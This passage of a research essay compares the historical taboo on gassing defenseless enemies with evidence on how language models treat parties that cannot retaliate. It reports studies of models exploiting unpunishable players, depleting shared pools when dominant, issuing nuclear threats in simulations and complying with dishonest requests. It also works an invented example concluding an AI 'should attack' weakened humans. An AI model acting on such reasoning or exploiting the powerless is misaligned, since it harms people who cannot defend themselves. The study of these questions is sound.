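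The remaining 23 came from only four wars: 18 from the First World War, two from the Iran–Iraq War, and three from the wars in Ethiopia and China combined. Most of the belligerents in the First World War were responding to one another, so the 23 cases are not independent decisions. The statistical model adjusted for the rarity of the outcome, but it cannot make up for the shortage of wars in which the victim had masks but no gas, or gas but no masks.

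Allison and Herzog also object that the study assumed every capable state would use gas unless deterrence or a taboo stopped it. They think gas is useful mainly against people who are crowded together, fixed in place and badly protected, and that modern armies seldom are. The trench warfare of the Iran–Iraq War was an exception. On this view, gas had become nearly obsolete in wars between states well before the 1993 treaty banned its possession.

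The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) makes a similar point about that treaty, which came after nuclear weapons had left the major powers with little use for gas. This is a problem for any test that measures the norm by the growth of agreements. Because treaties, nuclear arsenals and more mobile armies all spread over the same decades, a fall in the use of gas will correlate with each of them.

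Price and Tannenwald reject the claim that states ban only useless weapons, because armies have often judged gas to be useful. The attacks in Ethiopia and China support them. Gas was useful at Yichang in 1941, sixteen years after the Geneva Protocol. But it was useful against men without good masks, as Allison and Herzog would also expect.

Limiting the data to wars between states leaves out many of the most defenseless victims, such as the Berbers of the Rif, and also the Ethiopians whom Italy gassed after declaring the war over, including the people at Zeret. Allison and Herzog compiled their own list of first uses from 1900 to 2019, with one entry for each user in each conflict, and included civil wars and insurgencies. They found that attacks inside states continued into the present century, and that most uses of the past eighty years had hit civilians. Their list fits both fear of retaliation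 and military usefulness as explanations, since villagers rarely have gas to retaliate with or masks to protect themselves, but it gives little support to a strong universal norm.

### Attitudes to gas in surveys

Surveys can measure norms more directly than wars can, although they record what people say instead of what governments do. In the most relevant one, from 1944, the US Army asked a representative sample of its enlisted men in Hawaii about using chemical weapons on Japan. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) reports that 24 percent favored starting to use them and another 67 percent favored using them only in retaliation.

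Most of these soldiers therefore opposed using gas first, even in a total war with an enemy that had used gas in China. This could reflect a norm against first use, but the men also had a personal interest in avoiding a gas war they would have had to fight. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons. The study takes this as a sign that a visceral experience can strengthen a taboo, but the exposure might equally have taught the men to fear retaliation.

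Research described by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) found that about 10 percent of Americans openly support using chemical weapons in war, while another 15 percent or so privately support it but hide this when asked directly. For the second group, the norm changes only what they admit. The Italian government similarly concealed its use of gas.

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (*Too brutal for war*, 2026) tried to separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to judge twenty imaginary strikes each, shown in pairs, on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the number of deaths and the chance of success. The death toll affected people's judgments most, but they still approved of chemical strikes much less than conventional ones with the same death toll and chance of success. They often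 preferred a less effective or more lethal attack if it used a weapon they found acceptable.

This is the best evidence that an aversion to chemical weapons now exists apart from the harm they do. It is weaker evidence about attacks on defenseless parties. The respondents came from an online panel, and the imaginary targets belonged to China and Russia, both nuclear powers. The survey did not vary the enemy's ability to retaliate, so some respondents may have rejected a chemical strike because they feared retaliation. Allison and colleagues note that in earlier surveys, Americans were more willing to support a nuclear strike when the enemy had no nuclear weapons.

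## AI systems and parties that cannot retaliate

An AI system may one day deal with people, states or weaker AI systems that cannot punish it. Little research covers exactly this situation. The nearest evidence comes from economic games played by language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and from a few papers on law and game theory. This research is not about gas warfare, so comparing such cases with Ethiopia and China is an inference from similar incentives.

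### Why threats stop working

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5, which is 2 more than for cooperating, and the other gets nothing. If the players keep meeting, the victim can defect from then on, which leaves the first defector with 1 point a round instead of 3.

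Whether this threat is enough depends on how much the players care about the future. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Let P be what the defector earns in each round after the victim responds. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − d), and defecting is worth 5 + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation pays when

d ≥ 2/(5 − P)

If P is 1, a player must value the next round at least half as much as this one for cooperation to last. If the victim can punish only weakly and P is 2.5, that minimum rises to 0.8 times as much. Once P reaches 3, even a very patient player has no reason to cooperate, because the defector does at least as well under punishment as it did by cooperating. If the victim cannot punish at all, P stays at 5.

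Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind when Italy and Japan attacked them with gas. An AI system dealing with people who cannot punish it would be in a position like that of Italy and Japan. Outside enforcement or its own values would have to restrain it, unless it gained more from working with those people than it could take by force.

### Giving with and without a threat

Two games help separate fear of punishment from other motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, so *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes it as a pure measure of prosociality, or willingness to benefit others.

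People give away about 28 percent of the money in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, according to a review cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). They offer about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, according to a review cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The difference of 12 percentage points roughly measures how much more people offer to avoid a refusal.

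In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator and ultimatum games on four models, with an imaginary $100 and 100 valid answers for each role. In the dictator game, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave $50 every time, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 also gave more than people do. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people. Wang and colleagues plot these offers instead of listing averages, but the pattern suggests that the threat of refusal raises GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's offers less than it raises people's.

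GPT-4o was also a very weak opponent. In all 100 trials in which it could refuse, it was willing to accept as little as $1. A weaker AI system may therefore be defenseless because it does not punish its opponent even when it can.

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models as dictators in the dictator game, usually with an imaginary $10. They worded the task in ten neutral ways and ran each wording ten times. Most models tended to split the money equally, but some, including versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, often gave away more than half. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), this generosity goes back at least to GPT-3.5, which a 2023 experiment found fairer than people.

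In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that models that reason step by step before answering give less in the dictator game than standard models. They compared four standard models with reasoning versions and ran the game 100 times with each.

| Developer | Standard version gave | Reasoning version gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49.6% (GPT-4o) | 42.0% (o1) |
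| Google | 47.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 29.7% (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 48.8% (V3) | 27.6% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 41.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 32.1% (extended thinking) |

The recipient was equally powerless in every case, so a change in the threat cannot explain the drop. Even R1 gave about as much as people do. But o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of trials, and the average amount given does not help the recipients in those trials. Li and Shirado tested the ultimatum game only from the recipient's side, so their results do not show how much the same models would offer under threat of rejection.

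Figures for both games from the same recent model are hard to find. Affonso's study of 25 newer models found that Anthropic's offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. Its best evidence on unpunished behavior comes from ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the models knew which round was the last and nobody could punish a defection in it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, the last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely. A player restrained only by the prospect of punishment would behave this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in any round, so the threat of punishment made little difference to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people.

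Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. Another possible explanation is reciprocity. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57 percent of the time in any round where about 60 percent of opponents had just cooperated.

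If this is the explanation, the model kept returning favors out of habit in a round where doing so no longer benefited it. Such a habit would protect a powerless party only while the model classified that party as cooperative. This limit is serious, since Italy excused its gas attacks by citing Ethiopian atrocities, but applying the Italian case to AI is an inference.

### One dominant player

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one player more power than the rest in a game where four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever they left doubled, up to $120. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed. They could keep a full pool going indefinitely by taking no more than half of it between them each round.

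In one version a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than $30. In another a "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
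| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 shared the pool successfully as an equal and as a boss, but the pool always collapsed in games with a king. The boss and king roles differed only in how much the dominant player was allowed to take. A model's good record among equals or under firm limits is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave without limits.

The collapses also hurt the players who caused them. Average total earnings in GPT-5's groups fell from 925 when the players were equals to 185 when one was king. Poor planning may therefore explain some of the damage, along with disregard for the weaker players. Each version was run only five times, which is a very small sample.

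In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises. All three readily made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated a less extreme choice it had made. No model offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

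*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes Payne's conclusion that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment to nuclear escalation" and says that every model readily crossed nuclear thresholds. That claim is stronger than the counts suggest if threats are excluded. Price and Tannenwald had already compared the nuclear taboo with the taboo on gas. A simulation closer to the gas cases would give only one side a decisive weapon, but such simulations are hard to find.

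### What the tests cannot show

Wang and colleagues point out that researchers cannot pay a language model real money and can only tell it to act as if the payoffs counted, so a model that gives away an imaginary $50 loses nothing it could have used. The lack of real stakes matters because Italy did not use gas in Ethiopia until its army was in trouble. By analogy, a model might treat the powerless fairly when it has nothing to lose, but badly when they stand in the way of its goals.

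Models' training data probably also includes writing about these games. Li and Shirado did not tell their players that one game would be repeated, partly because the models might have learned the best strategy from published research. A model that recognizes a famous fairness experiment may give the answer it associates with fairness.

Rewording a game can change how a language model plays it, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) rewrote each of seven tasks in 40 ways. They measured how much predictions based on some wordings differed from predictions based on the wording under test, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). The average was 0.05 for choosing between lotteries, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. Most of the models were small, but the games most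 relevant to defenseless parties were among the hardest to predict from other wordings.

Asking a model about its preferences may not help much either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the final round of several games with predictions from their separately measured preferences. Every model earned more for itself in every game than predicted, so a developer who relied on such measurements would expect too much restraint.

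### Values trained into the system

Developers can try to shape an AI system's values through training before they release it. The gas cases have no equivalent, since nobody could shape Mussolini's values this way before he went to war. Anthropic's published constitution and OpenAI's published Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's use of written principles in training may explain why its models behave so consistently, but says that observing finished models cannot establish the cause.

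*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model's generosity toward a powerless recipient depends on its internal features. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that gave 46.4 percent in the dictator game. Calling it "a selfish decision maker" in the instructions reduced this to 22.1 percent. They then found internal features that differed between generous and selfish instructions. Changing the strength of these features raised or lowered the model's giving, even with the instructions unchanged. It had similar effects in the ultimatum game but hardly affected answers to arithmetic puzzles.

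Developers might use such methods to make a system kinder, but anyone else with access to its internals could use them to make it less kind. Values can also change between versions. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. People who cannot retaliate would have little protection if the next version treated them worse.

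Trained values may also leave some parties out, as the norm against gas may have done. A developer could write excellent principles with its customers in mind and say little about foreigners, people without access to the system, or other AI systems. Training data could unintentionally produce a similar gap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites research in which models expressed different values in Arabic and English. This shows that a model's values can depend on context, but not that it would treat Arabic speakers worse. The idea that a trained norm could be conditional like the norm against gas is therefore an inference. Experiments could test it by varying the powerless recipient.

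### Legal rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. In the published version, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal models to argue that humans and AI systems are now likely to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to permanently disable or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would badly damage both. They argue that a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little to change this, but that economic rights would allow many small exchanges over a long period, with gains far greater than those from war.

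They draw the comparison with states themselves, arguing that trade would keep the peace between humans and AI systems for the same reasons that economic interdependence does between states. They defend the rights as protection for humans and do not rely on the welfare of AI systems.

Published criticism of the proposal is still sparse. An online reply, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, accepts the proposal's analysis of how mutual fear could lead to attack, but questions whether that outcome is inevitable. The model also describes two sides that can each destroy the other, which is a more serious problem for defenseless parties because trade gives less protection to a side that cannot fight back.

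As an invented example, suppose an AI system gains 2 units a year from trade with humans and values each year at 90 percent of the one before. Trading forever is then worth 20 units to it. If it could seize 30 units by force but would lose 15 doing so, it would gain a net 15 and should prefer to trade. If humans became so weak that it would lose only 5, it would gain a net 25 and should attack. Gains from trade therefore protect people best when they can still resist or have a lot to sell. The right to sue also depends on courts that can enforce their judgments against the stronger party.

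### Enforcement by others

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studies third-party enforcement without a court. He begins by asking why an advanced species that meets a much weaker one in space should share anything with it. In his game, every player writes a strategy that the others can read, and everyone takes a turn as dictator. A language model acts only as referee, applying each strategy to each opponent.

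One strategy, which Glass calls Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Anyone who exploits the generous therefore later loses the share they would have received from a protector, a player using Chivalry. If players divide a sum of 60 and money has diminishing returns, an exploiter gains about 0.68 units of satisfaction by taking everything from one generous player, but loses 3.43 when a protector refuses to share. One protector can therefore deter the exploitation of up to five generous players, and two can protect ten.

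The result depends on the exploiter needing something from the protectors later. An AI system that expected to stay dominant would have no such need. The protectors must also be willing to act. Italy needed foreign oil and the Suez Canal in 1935, but League of Nations members did not cut off its access to either.

Enforcement can also hurt the people it should protect. In another of Glass's strategies, a player refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who share with everybody. This strategy came second in his tournament of nine, and Chivalry came third. Always sharing came eighth, and never sharing came last.

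AI systems might act as enforcers themselves, but the evidence is mixed. Li and Shirado let models pay to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 100, but o1 in only 59. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which four players each choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The chance to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of language models, which often punished whoever had contributed most. Even victims who could retaliate might not restrain such systems.

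Limits on power do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. In Borah's game, GPT-4o preserved the pool with or without the $30 cap, but for GPT-5 the cap saved the pool in every run. Governments or developers could limit the money, computing power or weapons that an AI system can control. Four of the six models did worse with a capped boss than as equals, so a cap set too high may not be enough.

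### AI systems under human orders

The parallel with 1935–1945 is closest when a government uses an AI system against a weaker opponent. People would then decide whether to attack, and their motives could be the same as those of the Italian and Japanese leaders. The system's values would matter mainly if it could refuse an order.

Affonso cites an experiment in which language models complied with dishonest requests 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people. Lying about money is very different from attacking civilians, which developers may train models to refuse much more firmly. But the result suggests that a model can make generous choices on its own and still do what a less generous person asks.

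Human subordinates sometimes slowed the use of these weapons, as Badoglio may have done with germ weapons, but they did not do so reliably. An AI system trained to refuse orders to use them could be more dependable, if the government giving the orders could not retrain it.
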